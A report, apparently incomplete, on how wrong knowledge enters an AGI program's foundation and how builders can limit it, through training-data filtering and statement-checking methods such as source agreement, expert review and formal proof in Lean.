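# Inaccurate knowledge in the foundations of an AGI program: why errors cannot be filtered out completely and how to work around them

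## What an AGI program is built on and how wrong knowledge gets into it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that could handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people handle, but researchers have not agreed on a definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and capable as that of a well-educated adult, measured on ten abilities worth ten points each. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition and several others, arguing that human cognition is not general either. Under any of these definitions, an AGI program, meaning a software project that aims to build such a system, needs a very large stock of knowledge about the world to start with, and some of it will be wrong.

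Hendrycks and colleagues list general knowledge as one of ten abilities, and by their scoring GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, already had nine of the ten points for it. The score measures how broadly a system knows things most educated people have come across, so a system can do well and still contain a great many false statements about everything else.

In this report, a *piece of knowledge* is one statement, rule or concept that the system can use, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The *foundation* consists of the pieces from which the system derives or learns others. The *error rate* of a body of knowledge is the share of its pieces that are wrong. At an error rate of one percent, a million statements include ten thousand wrong ones.

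### Three kinds of foundation

The oldest method is to have people write the knowledge down, one statement at a time. Lenat (1995) reports in *CYC* that his common-sense database, Cyc, contains about a million handwritten statements like "You have to be awake to eat." People can read these statements, so someone can find a wrong one and delete it. Errors come from the writers, who make slips, hold outdated beliefs, or understand the same word differently.

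Most current programs learn from text instead, using a language model. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives almost all the probability to "Paris". The model computes these probabilities with a network of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between units are numbers called *weights*, and large models have billions of them. Whatever the model has learned about France is stored across these weights, not in any single one.

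*Training* is the procedure that sets the weights. The weights start out arbitrary, and so do the predictions. The training software takes a passage of real text, compares the model's prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. Then it moves on to the next passage and does the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which a model goes through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In a second stage, post-training, developers refine the model using selected examples, human ratings, or tasks such as mathematics where software can verify the answer.

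Pre-training fits a model to its text without checking whether the text is true. Suppose that 30 of every 100 passages about the capital of Australia name Sydney, and that nothing else in those passages shows which ones are wrong. The weights that fit this text best give Sydney a probability of about 30 percent. Developers clean the text beforehand, but any errors that remain train the model exactly as true sentences do, and the trained model doesn't store them as separate entries that could be deleted.

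The third kind of foundation is knowledge that the system itself produces. A rule-based program applies its rules to the statements it has and stores the conclusions. Lenat counts millions of these in Cyc, in addition to the million statements written by hand. NELL, a Carnegie Mellon program that read web pages for years, kept adding what it extracted to its own store. Developers also increasingly train language models on text that other models wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a large model whose written-out reasoning was used to train smaller ones. A wrong premise or a single bad step is enough to introduce an error in these ways, and the error may be one that no person ever believed.

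Real programs mix all three. For example, a model trained on web text may query a database that people maintain and write notes that it reads the next day.

### Six ways to be wrong

The word "false" covers only part of what can be the matter with a piece of knowledge.

- It can be plainly false, like the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a paper on tests of truthfulness for language models, sets against it the fact that imaging shows nearly all regions active during normal activities.
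- It can be out of date. "Who's the president of the United States?" is one of the general-knowledge questions of Hendrycks and colleagues, and a stored answer goes wrong on the day a successor takes office, though nobody has touched it.
- It can be true only in some context. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, as a line in Cyc has it, and Lenat points out that during heart surgery this is wrong.
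- It can be a useful approximation that someone takes as exact. A year has 365 days, which is fine for planning a holiday. A calendar built on it drifts about ten days from the seasons in forty years.
- It can be a badly formed concept. If "fish" means any animal that lives in the sea and swims, whales are fish, and the true statement that fish breathe through gills now yields a false one about whales.
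- It can be a wrong link between true facts. A man takes a pill for his cold, the cold is gone a week later, and he concludes that the pill cured it.

A *check* is a test of whether one particular statement is true, and it returns either "true" or "false". This works for the brain myth, and for the statement about the president if it carries a date. For the statement about noses, neither verdict is right until someone adds the circumstances in which it is supposed to hold. For the 365-day year, both verdicts do damage, because "false" throws away something useful and "true" allows a calendar-maker to rely on it. That statement needs a margin of error, which a true/false verdict can't express.

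A concept cannot be checked for truth. "Fish", for example, is a way of sorting animals, and only sentences that use it can be true or false. In a short essay on how an AI could verify its own knowledge, Sutton (2001) calls this a major problem for hand-built databases, because the people who enter statements must use the same categories and mean the same things by them. He proposes testing a concept by whether it works in practice. A system that can try to sit on things can improve its concept of a chair by measuring whether it succeeds.

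Wrong links between facts are harder to catch when the text doesn't state them. A stated link ("the pill cured him") can be checked like any other statement, but often the link is only implied by the order of the facts. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a woman whose partner is violent, who then leaves him and later goes out with another man. If the outing is moved to the beginning and the events themselves are unchanged, she seems to be to blame for the violence. The researchers built 1,303 test cases on this pattern from summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, a separate algorithm shuffled them, and the model then wrote them up in the new order as a smooth narrative. The researchers measured how often existing methods rated the faithful summary above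 the shuffled one. FactScore, which splits a text into single facts and checks each against the source, scored 50.45 on a scale where random guessing scores 50.

The same language model that did the checking inside FactScore scored 64.23 when it judged the whole text at once, which was the best result among the existing methods but still poor. These were models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well read whole texts better. A stronger model would not obviously fix the splitting method, though, because every fact on its list is true. Zheng and colleagues propose also checking the order of events, which improved on the other splitting methods by more than eight percent.

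*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, accepts that logic is limited in this way, since a claim can follow soundly from its premises while a reader infers more than the premises support. It adds that the objection is weaker for arithmetic claims. VeriFin, a tool that compares financial claims with the figures companies have filed, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while competing methods accepted between 6 and 92. The two-verdict check therefore works very well for one part of the list above, but builders get into trouble when they rely on it for the rest.

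### Random and coherent errors

How errors relate to one another matters as much as what is wrong with each. *Random errors* are unrelated, so wrong versions conflict with one another, while *coherent errors* follow a consistent false rule or story, so wrong versions support one another.

Suppose ten pupils work out 3 × (4 + 5) and only three get the right answer, 27. If the other seven make unrelated slips, they might write 21, 24, 26, 28, 29, 32 and 37. Although 70 percent of the answers are wrong, 27 appears three times and each wrong answer only once, so a reader who knows no arithmetic can find the right answer by counting. But if the seven have all learned the false rule that a × (b + c) equals a × b + c, they all write 3 × 4 + 5 = 17. The error rate is the same, but a reader who counts will now choose 17, because it appears seven times.

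The false rule comes from Krestnikov (2026), *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, who trained small language models on text with both kinds of error. In one problem, where the correct answer is 2x + 15, a random error changes the answer to 2x + 11, while the false rule changes it to 2x + 5 and produces the corresponding mistake in every other problem of the same type. He also put both kinds of error into encyclopedia articles. For random errors, he replaced each name with an arbitrary one of the same type. For coherent errors, he changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", so the articles were false but still agreed with each other.

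Coherent errors can be detected, but only by a test that uses knowledge from outside the rule. The false rule gives 17 for 3 × (4 + 5) but 19 for 3 × (5 + 4), and since 4 + 5 and 5 + 4 are the same number, something must be wrong. Comparing worksheets from the same classroom would never reveal the error, no matter how many were compared.

Any of the six faults can be random or coherent. A plain falsehood can be random, like a mistyped birth date, or coherent, like the ten-percent myth, which thousands of people repeat in the same form. Badly formed concepts mostly cause coherent errors, because a concept sorts every new case in the same way.

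### Why an error in the foundation costs more

The *dependents* of a piece of knowledge are the pieces that the system derived or learned from it. Suppose a town has 50 shops, and a household assistant has stored the premise that all of them close on Sunday.

```
every shop in town closes on Sunday
 ├─ the bakery closes on Sunday
 ├─ the pharmacy closes on Sunday
 ├─ the bookshop closes on Sunday
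 └─ ... and 47 more
```

An error in the line about the bakery affects only that line, but an error in the premise removes the support for all 50 conclusions at once. Some of them may still be true. Perhaps 35 of the shops do close, and the assistant is right about those by luck, but it has no good reason to rely on any of the 50.

If this premise is one of 20, each with 50 conclusions, there are 1,020 pieces in total. One wrong conclusion affects 1 piece, or 0.1 percent, while one wrong premise affects 51, or 5 percent. Both cases start with a single mistake, so a low error rate in the foundation is weak reassurance until we know where in the tree the errors are. The conclusions may also have dependents. If each of the 50 supports one shopping plan, the wrong premise has 100 dependents.

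In medicine, researchers have measured how far unreliable results spread. A meta-analysis pools several clinical trials into one estimate, and doctors' guidelines draw on such estimates, so both depend on the trials. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025), known as the VITALITY study, started from 1,330 retracted trials, found 847 systematic reviews that used data from them in their calculations, and recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without them. According to a later summary in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, removing the trials changed the direction of the effect in 8.4 percent of the affected meta-analyses and its statistical significance in 16.0 percent. Distorted reviews had been used in 157 guideline documents, and only 5 percent of the reviews were corrected after the retraction.

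Those percentages also show how the shop example exaggerates the harm from a wrong premise. In about 84 percent of the meta-analyses, the finding on significance stayed the same, presumably because other, sound trials supported the same conclusion. A conclusion with several independent supports can still hold after losing one. Each of the 50 lines about shops had only one support, which is when a wrong premise does the most harm.

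### The builder's problem

Sutton explains why the simplest safeguard, verifying everything before building on it, is much harder than it sounds. A statement like "there is a book on the table" takes a second to write, while even a small part of its verification involves seeing the book and feeling it in the hand. At ten minutes per statement, verifying a million statements would take one person about 83 working years, not far short of the person-century that Lenat reports for building Cyc. Training text contains orders of magnitude more statements, and the people or programs that verify them also make mistakes.

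So a builder has to work with a foundation that is partly wrong, without knowing which parts. The builder has to decide how to handle errors when choosing the text, checking single statements, training on what is left, storing it and reasoning from it, and what to do when an error is found after many other things already depend on it.

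## Filtering training text in bulk

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) took 200 billion documents from it, containing 240 trillion *tokens*, or word fragments. A person reading one document per second without a break would need more than 6,000 years to get through them, so builders use *filters*, automatic procedures that keep or discard whole documents.

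### The steps of a filtering pipeline

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the filters of Li and colleagues to a random sample of Common Crawl and measured how much text remained.

The language filter uses a small classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort documents into classes. The classifier scores how English each document looks, and the filter discards those below a threshold. The repetition filter discards a document if too many of its lines, paragraphs or short runs of words are duplicates, because very repetitive pages tend to contain little information. The stop-word filter discards text such as bare lists of product codes by keeping only documents with at least two occurrences of words from the list "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with".

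After these and similar rules, deduplication removes duplicate text, and a quality classifier keeps the documents that look most like a set of good examples.

| Filters applied to the raw text | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Language filter alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition filter alone | 45.3% |
| Stop-word filter alone | 50.4% |
| All the rule-based filters together | 13% |
| The same, plus deduplication and quality classifier | 2.1% |

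Multiplying the first three shares gives about 6 percent, but 13 percent passes all the rule-based filters because the filters overlap. For example, a page in Japanese fails both the language test and the stop-word test.

The rules don't check whether a page's claims are true. The sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false, but it is in English, does not repeat itself, and contains "the" and "of".

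### What a quality score measures

Li and colleagues trained their quality classifier on about 400,000 documents, none of which had been labelled true or false. Half were examples of good text, and half were a random sample of web pages that had passed the rule-based filters. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written answers to instructions, and from popular posts in a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier learned to tell the two halves apart, and the filter kept the tenth of the web text with the highest scores. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the score as a measure of resemblance to question-and-answer text. A false explanation can therefore score highly if it is friendly and well organised, such as one that repeats the myth that people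 use only ten percent of their brains.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper first posted as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, write down what an ideal classifier of this kind computes:

```
score = p_good / (p_good + p_web)
```

Here p_good is the document's probability in the collection of good examples, and p_web is its probability in ordinary web text. A document equally probable in both scores 0.5, and one three times as probable among the good examples scores 0.75.

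Because the score depends on a ratio, it can favor a document that is less typical of the good examples if that document is also rare on the ordinary web. Suppose document A has a p_good of 6 and a p_web of 6, in some small unit, while B has 3 and 1. B is half as typical of the good examples, but it scores 0.75 and A scores 0.5. Nait Saada and colleagues observed this effect in models with 350 million weights. As they made the selection stricter, the models generally answered more school science questions correctly. But for most collections of good examples, the models became worse at predicting the good examples once the selection was strict enough. With two of the collections, they became worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text.

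The researchers also tested whether text with a higher quality score is better to learn from, even for predicting text with a lower score. They first made some collections worse by scrambling the words in some documents. Models trained on the less scrambled collections mostly predicted the more scrambled ones better than models trained on those directly. Collections ranked by quality score showed no such pattern. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the score mostly reflects style and subject, and that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text.

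In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested the influence of style by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the manner of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. They scored both versions with three classifiers that rate how educational a page is from 0 to 5. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. At a threshold of 3, 5 to 7 percent of the pages, depending on the classifier, were rejected before the rewriting and accepted after it. These figures are approximate because the rewriting may also have changed some of the content. Part of the error comes from the ratings that such classifiers learn from, which a larger language model produces. On 100 pages chosen because rewriting had changed their scores a lot, human raters gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the language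 model did.

Developers can make accuracy an explicit criterion for filtering. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, describes a classifier trained on ratings that cover accuracy along with clarity, grammar, depth and other qualities. This is probably an improvement, but good grammar and clarity can still offset a false page's low accuracy, and the rating model may not detect the falsehood at all.

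### The arithmetic of a filter for truth

Suppose 5 percent of 1,000,000 statements are false. If form is unrelated to truth, a filter that judges only form keeps the same share of true and false statements. If it keeps 13 percent, 6,500 of the remaining 130,000 statements are false, so the error rate is still 5 percent. To lower the error rate, a filter has to discard a larger share of the false statements than of the true ones.

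Suppose the builder has a filter that does this quite well. Its *miss rate*, the share of false statements it lets through, is 10 percent, and it discards 10 percent of true statements.

```
               before       kept    discarded
true          950,000    855,000       95,000
false          50,000      5,000       45,000
total       1,000,000    860,000      140,000
error rate       5.0%      0.58%
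```

The error rate falls from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent, but 5,000 false statements remain, and about two thirds of what the filter discards is true. True statements outnumber false ones by 19 to 1 at the start, so wrongly rejecting even a small fraction of them removes many.

Most filters compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Raising the threshold makes a filter stricter, so it rejects more of both the inaccurate and the accurate text. The following numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

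| Threshold | False let through | True discarded | False statements left | True statements left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 30% | 2% | 15,000 | 931,000 | 1.6% |
| Medium | 10% | 10% | 5,000 | 855,000 | 0.58% |
| Strict | 2% | 40% | 1,000 | 570,000 | 0.18% |

Going from the loose threshold to the medium one removes 10,000 more false statements but also 76,000 true ones, or about 8 true statements for each false one. Going from medium to strict removes another 4,000 false statements and 285,000 true ones, or about 71 for each. The ratio rises because the looser thresholds have already removed the false statements that are easiest to detect. Those that remain at the strict threshold score as high as well-supported truths, so a threshold high enough to exclude them all would exclude nearly everything else too.

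Running the same filter a second time removes nothing more, because the filter computes the same score from the same text every time. All 860,000 statements that passed the first run will pass again, including the 5,000 false ones. The filter's miss rate is therefore 100 percent in the second run, not the 10 percent that would cut the 5,000 to 500. A filter with some randomness might catch a few borderline cases, but it would still miss the falsehoods that reliably get high scores.

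A second filter can help if its errors differ from those of the first. Nait Saada and colleagues filtered a large web collection, used the top 20 percent as the good examples for a new classifier, and then kept only the top 1 percent by its scores. They raised a model's accuracy on exam questions from 50.1 to 53.8 percent, but did not count false statements.

### True text that filters discard

Real filters also discard useful text, like the 95,000 true statements in the example. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's Alice AI team describes searching the web for pages that help answer factual questions and confirming that training on them improved a model's answers. The team then looked for the same pages in its own training text and found only 35 percent of them. Another 41 percent had never entered the raw collection, and the filters had removed the remaining 24 percent.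 The filters had therefore discarded about four in ten of the useful pages the team had collected.

Part of the problem was a small classifier that seems to have been rejecting valuable text. The team compared it with one sixteen times as large. The two did about equally well on ordinary classification tests but ranked documents differently, and adding the documents that the larger one scored highest gave the most consistent gains. Running the larger classifier on everything would have taken more than 200,000 GPU hours, so the team first applied permissive filters that need little computation, then ran the large classifier on only about 5 percent of the collection. This keeps roughly 95 percent of the relevant documents with less than a tenth of the computation.

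Rules made for ordinary prose can do even more damage to technical text. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), commonly used rule-based filters would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in Beam's web text on science, programming and mathematics. This amounts to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13 percent of all the unique text used for the model. Program code would probably fail such filters because it repeats lines and contains few English stop words. Beam's developers sorted pages by subject, then filtered each subject separately.

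### Whether to filter at all

Filters are still worth using, mainly because they save computation, even though they discard so much good text and let falsehoods through. Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly text that had passed their filters. It scored 64 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, scored 66 percent but took 6.6 times as much computation to train. A builder who has enough computation to train on only 2.6 trillion tokens out of 240 trillion must leave out about 99 percent anyway, so it makes sense to leave out the worst text.

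Exam scores may overstate how well this kind of filter works, because text that resembles questions and answers also resembles exams. *Gaperon* describes a test that hid 35 exam documents in a large web collection to see how different classifiers ranked them. It argues that the classifier of Li and colleagues increases the share of leaked test questions in the training text. Li's team had already found that scores rose slightly when they removed the overlaps they could find with MMLU and one other test, so leaked questions probably don't explain much of the gain.

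The best filter becomes looser as the amount of computation used for training grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared keeping the top 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of a collection. The strictest setting worked best with little computation, but looser ones overtook it as computation increased. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports a similar reversal for models that learn from pictures with captions. The filtered collection held only a tenth of the data, and by the time unfiltered data overtook it, training had gone through each filtered example about 32 times. Each repetition of an example teaches a model less. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) likewise expect the small size of heavily filtered collections to become a practical constraint. By a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight,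 a model with a trillion weights needs 20 trillion tokens, while the pipeline of Li and colleagues yields 3.8 trillion.

Mohri and colleagues studied the limit of this trend by asking which text produces the best model when computation is unlimited. They lacked the resources to train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They made five filtered versions of the smallest sample, one for each row of the first table above. Across the experiments they trained models with 15 million to 7 billion weights, often on the same text many times, and looked for the best result they could get from each collection.

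The main measure was *prediction loss*, averaged over three collections of cleaner text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Blind guessing would give about 10.8. The best model in the comparison had a billion weights and learned from unfiltered text. It reached 3.37, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 29 for the right token.

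At 15 million weights, the model trained on unfiltered text did worse than those trained on the four less strictly filtered versions and showed no sign of catching up. From 330 million weights upwards, models trained on unfiltered text overtook those trained on any of the five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models did so sooner. Because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which is very little to learn from, the researchers repeated that comparison with 100 million strictly filtered tokens. Unfiltered text still gave better results.

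They also deliberately added two kinds of junk, random strings of letters and extra web documents with their words shuffled. The random strings hurt larger models less. The shuffled documents even helped. At 330 million weights, models trained with them overtook the model trained without them after about 11 billion tokens of training, except where the shuffled text was eight times the size of the original sample. Mohri and colleagues suggest that shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn that they are connected.

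A larger body of text needs a larger model before the filters become unnecessary. A model with a billion weights reached the crossing point after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after ten passes through the 10-billion-token sample. A model with 80 million weights reached it on the smaller sample but never on the larger one. The researchers extrapolated from such measurements to the full 240 trillion tokens, which they compared only with the filtered version that keeps 13 percent of the text. Two methods of extrapolation both put the crossing point near 10^30 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The researchers estimate that the largest current training runs use about 5 × 10^26, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

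This extrapolates a long way, from 10 billion tokens to 24,000 times as many. One of the two methods assumes four passes through the text. At the usual six operations per weight per token, 10^30 operations would then train a model with about 170 trillion weights. The experiments also left out mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which only part of the network processes each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that repeated text harms these models more than others. It also found that unfiltered text without repetition beat strictly filtered text with repetition, but a moderate filter was probably better than either. For any budget a builder is likely to have in the next few years, moderate filtering still looks like the right choice.

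### What prediction loss leaves out

None of these results shows that a model trained on unfiltered text is more truthful. Like the pre-training objective, prediction loss doesn't measure truth, so a model that predicts a popular myth word for word scores well. Random letters are also a poor stand-in for falsehoods. Mohri and colleagues attribute the harmlessness of junk to a large model's ability to process it separately from good text, and they prove a version of this for a simple linear predictor whose kinds of input are perfectly distinguishable. A fluent false statement can't be distinguished from good text that cleanly.

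The researchers acknowledge this. They expect that a model trained often enough on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital, and they say that false text that looks just like good text could do harm. But they argue that Common Crawl contains little of it. To test this, they took exam questions from four subjects, searched for web documents with matching keywords, and had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The figures were 2.03 and 0.14 for astronomy, 2.67 and 0.17 for college biology, and 5.89 and zero for world religions.

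This is only partly reassuring. In the three sciences, 6 to 8 percent of the documents that took a position took the wrong one, slightly more than the 5 percent in the example of a million statements. Exam questions also have settled answers, and the web may be much less accurate on subjects with popular myths.

Mohri and colleagues also derive how much a filter could help. In their simplified model, the probability of a correct answer is the share of correct passages among those similar to the question. Call this share p, and let r be the chance that the filter keeps a wrong passage divided by the chance that it keeps a correct one. Filtering then changes the share to

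```
p / (p + (1 − p) × r)
```

The truth filter from the example keeps 10 percent of the false statements and 90 percent of the true ones, so r is 1/9. If 95 percent of the passages are correct before filtering, the share of correct passages rises to 99.4 percent. If only half are correct, it rises to 90 percent, so the filter helps far more on questions where the web is divided. But r can be greater than 1. For example, a quality classifier might keep 2 percent of the wrong passages about a subject and 1 percent of the correct ones, because the people who spread a myth about it write more clearly than the specialists. If 95 percent of the passages were correct before filtering, that share then falls to about 90 percent, and the error rate nearly doubles.

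A builder can check for this by having specialists judge samples of statements on the subject from before and after filtering. If the filtered sample is less accurate, loosening the filter for that subject will bring back the specialists' pages, along with much badly written text.

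## Checking single statements: what each method catches and what it lets through

Checking a single statement takes far more work than filtering documents in bulk, so it makes sense to start with the statements that the most other knowledge will depend on. Builders can compare a statement across sources, compare it with what the system already accepts, ask an expert about it, prove it, test a prediction that follows from it, or have a language model examine its own claims.

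The choice of method can decide whether a true statement is accepted. In the early 1980s two doctors in Australia, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, claimed that a bacterium caused many stomach ulcers. They were right, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. But at the time most doctors blamed ulcers on stress and acid, and most believed that bacteria could not live in the stomach. A builder who checked the claim in 1982 by comparing sources, looking for conflicts with accepted knowledge or asking experts would have rejected it.

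### Agreement among sources

To check a statement by agreement, a program collects sources that deal with it and accepts the version that most of them give. This catches random errors well, because unrelated mistakes seldom coincide. Suppose each source answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If three independent sources agree, the probability that they are right is

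```
0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 = 98.5%
```

If two of them copied the third, their agreement adds nothing, and the probability stays at 80 percent.

Sources often copy one another, so a program that counts them can become more confident in a mistake each time it is repeated. In February 2009, shortly before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous user added "Wilhelm" to the long list of his first names on German Wikipedia. Several newspapers and news sites published the list with the invented name. When Wikipedia editors asked for evidence, others cited one of those news sites.

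Shared mistakes can be evidence of copying. If two lists of the minister's names both contain the mistaken "Wilhelm", they almost certainly have a common origin. Two correct lists would match even if they were compiled independently, so their agreement isn't evidence of copying. A builder can use this test only after finding at least one mistake. Otherwise the builder has to trace where each source got its information, and web pages often don't cite their sources.

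Agreement also works against new discoveries, since they start out with a single source. Nearly every textbook contradicted Warren and Marshall.

### Consistency with what is already accepted

A consistency check compares a new statement with those the system already accepts and rejects it if they conflict. If the system has accepted that Maria was born in 1950, the check rejects a statement that she finished school in 1948. It catches many errors, such as swapped names and impossible quantities, without needing an outside source. But it lets through any false statement that doesn't conflict with what the system already accepts, for example that Maria finished school in 1969 when she actually finished in 1968.

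The check does more damage when the accepted statements are themselves wrong. If a store were full of Krestnikov's altered encyclopedia articles, with Japan in place of France throughout, the check would accept another altered article and reject a correct one about France.

Checking new statements against a store can reject true ones, even when the store is mostly correct. Suppose 1,000 new statements conflict with the store, and that the new statement is wrong in 950 cases and the store in 50. A program that always sides with the store is right 95 percent of the time, but it discards all 50 statements that could have corrected the store. The claim about ulcers, for example, conflicted with an accepted but wrong belief about bacteria in the stomach. A builder does better to treat a conflict as a reason to check both statements another way.

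### Expert judgement

Experts judge the statement against what they know about the subject. They can notice faults that a true-or-false test misses, such as a missing condition or an answer to the wrong question.

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a computer-checked proof of problem 124, one of many that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other mathematicians whether this was important. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, answered that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had posed the problem in two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The computer check could not reveal this because the proof contained no mistake, and only somebody who knew the original paper could see that the harder version was still open.

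Experts also rely on signs that can mislead them. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians used to write badly and emphasize the wrong things, which warned readers. AI-written proofs look convincing whether they are right or wrong, so readers no longer get that warning.

Experts, too, can fail to verify a proof because it is so long. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages and relied on extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, the referees could not certify it as a whole even after years of review, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

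Finally, experts in a field learn from the same teachers and textbooks, so they can share the same mistakes. If you had asked ten stomach specialists in 1982 what causes ulcers, most would have given the same wrong answer.

### Formal proof

For a formal proof, someone writes the statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, in which every term has one exact meaning. The *kernel*, a small part of the Lean software, then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Length is much less of an obstacle for this method. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, reported that the organization that develops Lean ran its checker on the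 code and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after the announcement.

The kernel catches gaps and invalid steps, including those that experts overlook, but it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the axioms. For example, Euclid proved from his axioms that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. His proof is valid, but the axioms describe flat surfaces. On the Earth's surface, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round the globe from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees.

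Even in pure mathematics, the translation into Lean, or *formalization*, can go wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, begun at Google DeepMind. One contributor tried to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x + 5, by requiring the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But in Lean, 3x + 5 also has a coefficient of zero for x², x³ and every higher power. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any claim about "all polynomials with odd coefficients" was then trivially provable, because no polynomial could contradict it. The corrected definition covers only powers up to the highest one in the polynomial.

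The project's contributors have fixed 291 wrong formalizations. When they audited 100 statements they had already released for testing AI systems, they found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven of these differed only slightly, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than the intended claim.

Formalizations by AI can be much less accurate. igorrivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, tested Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic collection in mathematical analysis. Lean accepted Aristotle's proofs for 97.6 percent of the problems, but only 67.3 percent of the formal statements were right, so about a third of the time Aristotle proved a different theorem from the one in the book. The mathematician John Baez mentions that Aristotle also found a trivial proof for Erdős problem 480 because of an error in the formalization. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of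 Tensor Network Theory* (2026), some AI-written statements assumed facts that were supposed to be derived.

Builders can catch many of these errors by testing the formalization on easy cases. A test that 3x + 5 has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements for this purpose. Its contributors also run automatic provers that try both to prove and to disprove the statements in the collection, and they mostly find faulty formalizations this way.

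A correct formal theorem also doesn't guarantee that the explanation published with it is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, consisting of a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the two don't match. For instance, an estimate in OpenAI's paper requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five and so proves less.

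Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper is right. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. OpenAI took the formal statement of the problem from *Formal Conjectures*, so other people had written it before the proof existed, and the main result is less likely to have been mistranslated in a way that suits the proof. A builder who wants to store this work can therefore rely on the main theorem but has to check the paper's intermediate results separately.

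An AI translator can even repair a wrong argument without anyone noticing. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. Anyone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof would have thought the original argument was sound.

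The researchers also argue that translating ambiguous mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, so no translator can be right about every text. A translator could still be right about nearly all the texts that people write.

### Prediction and experiment

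To test a statement by experiment, we work out what we should observe if it is true, then check whether we observe it. An experiment produces information that nobody has written down yet, so it can overturn a belief that all the sources share. For example, Warren and Marshall claimed that bacteria cause ulcers. If so, ulcers should return less often after antibiotics have killed the bacteria. Doctors came to accept the claim after clinical trials confirmed this prediction.

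But false statements sometimes predict correctly. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, so someone in Sydney who believes that this closeness causes summer will see the prediction come true every year. They could discover the error by observing one January in London, where it is winter, but not by observing more of them in Sydney. A test is most useful when the statement and its rivals predict different things.

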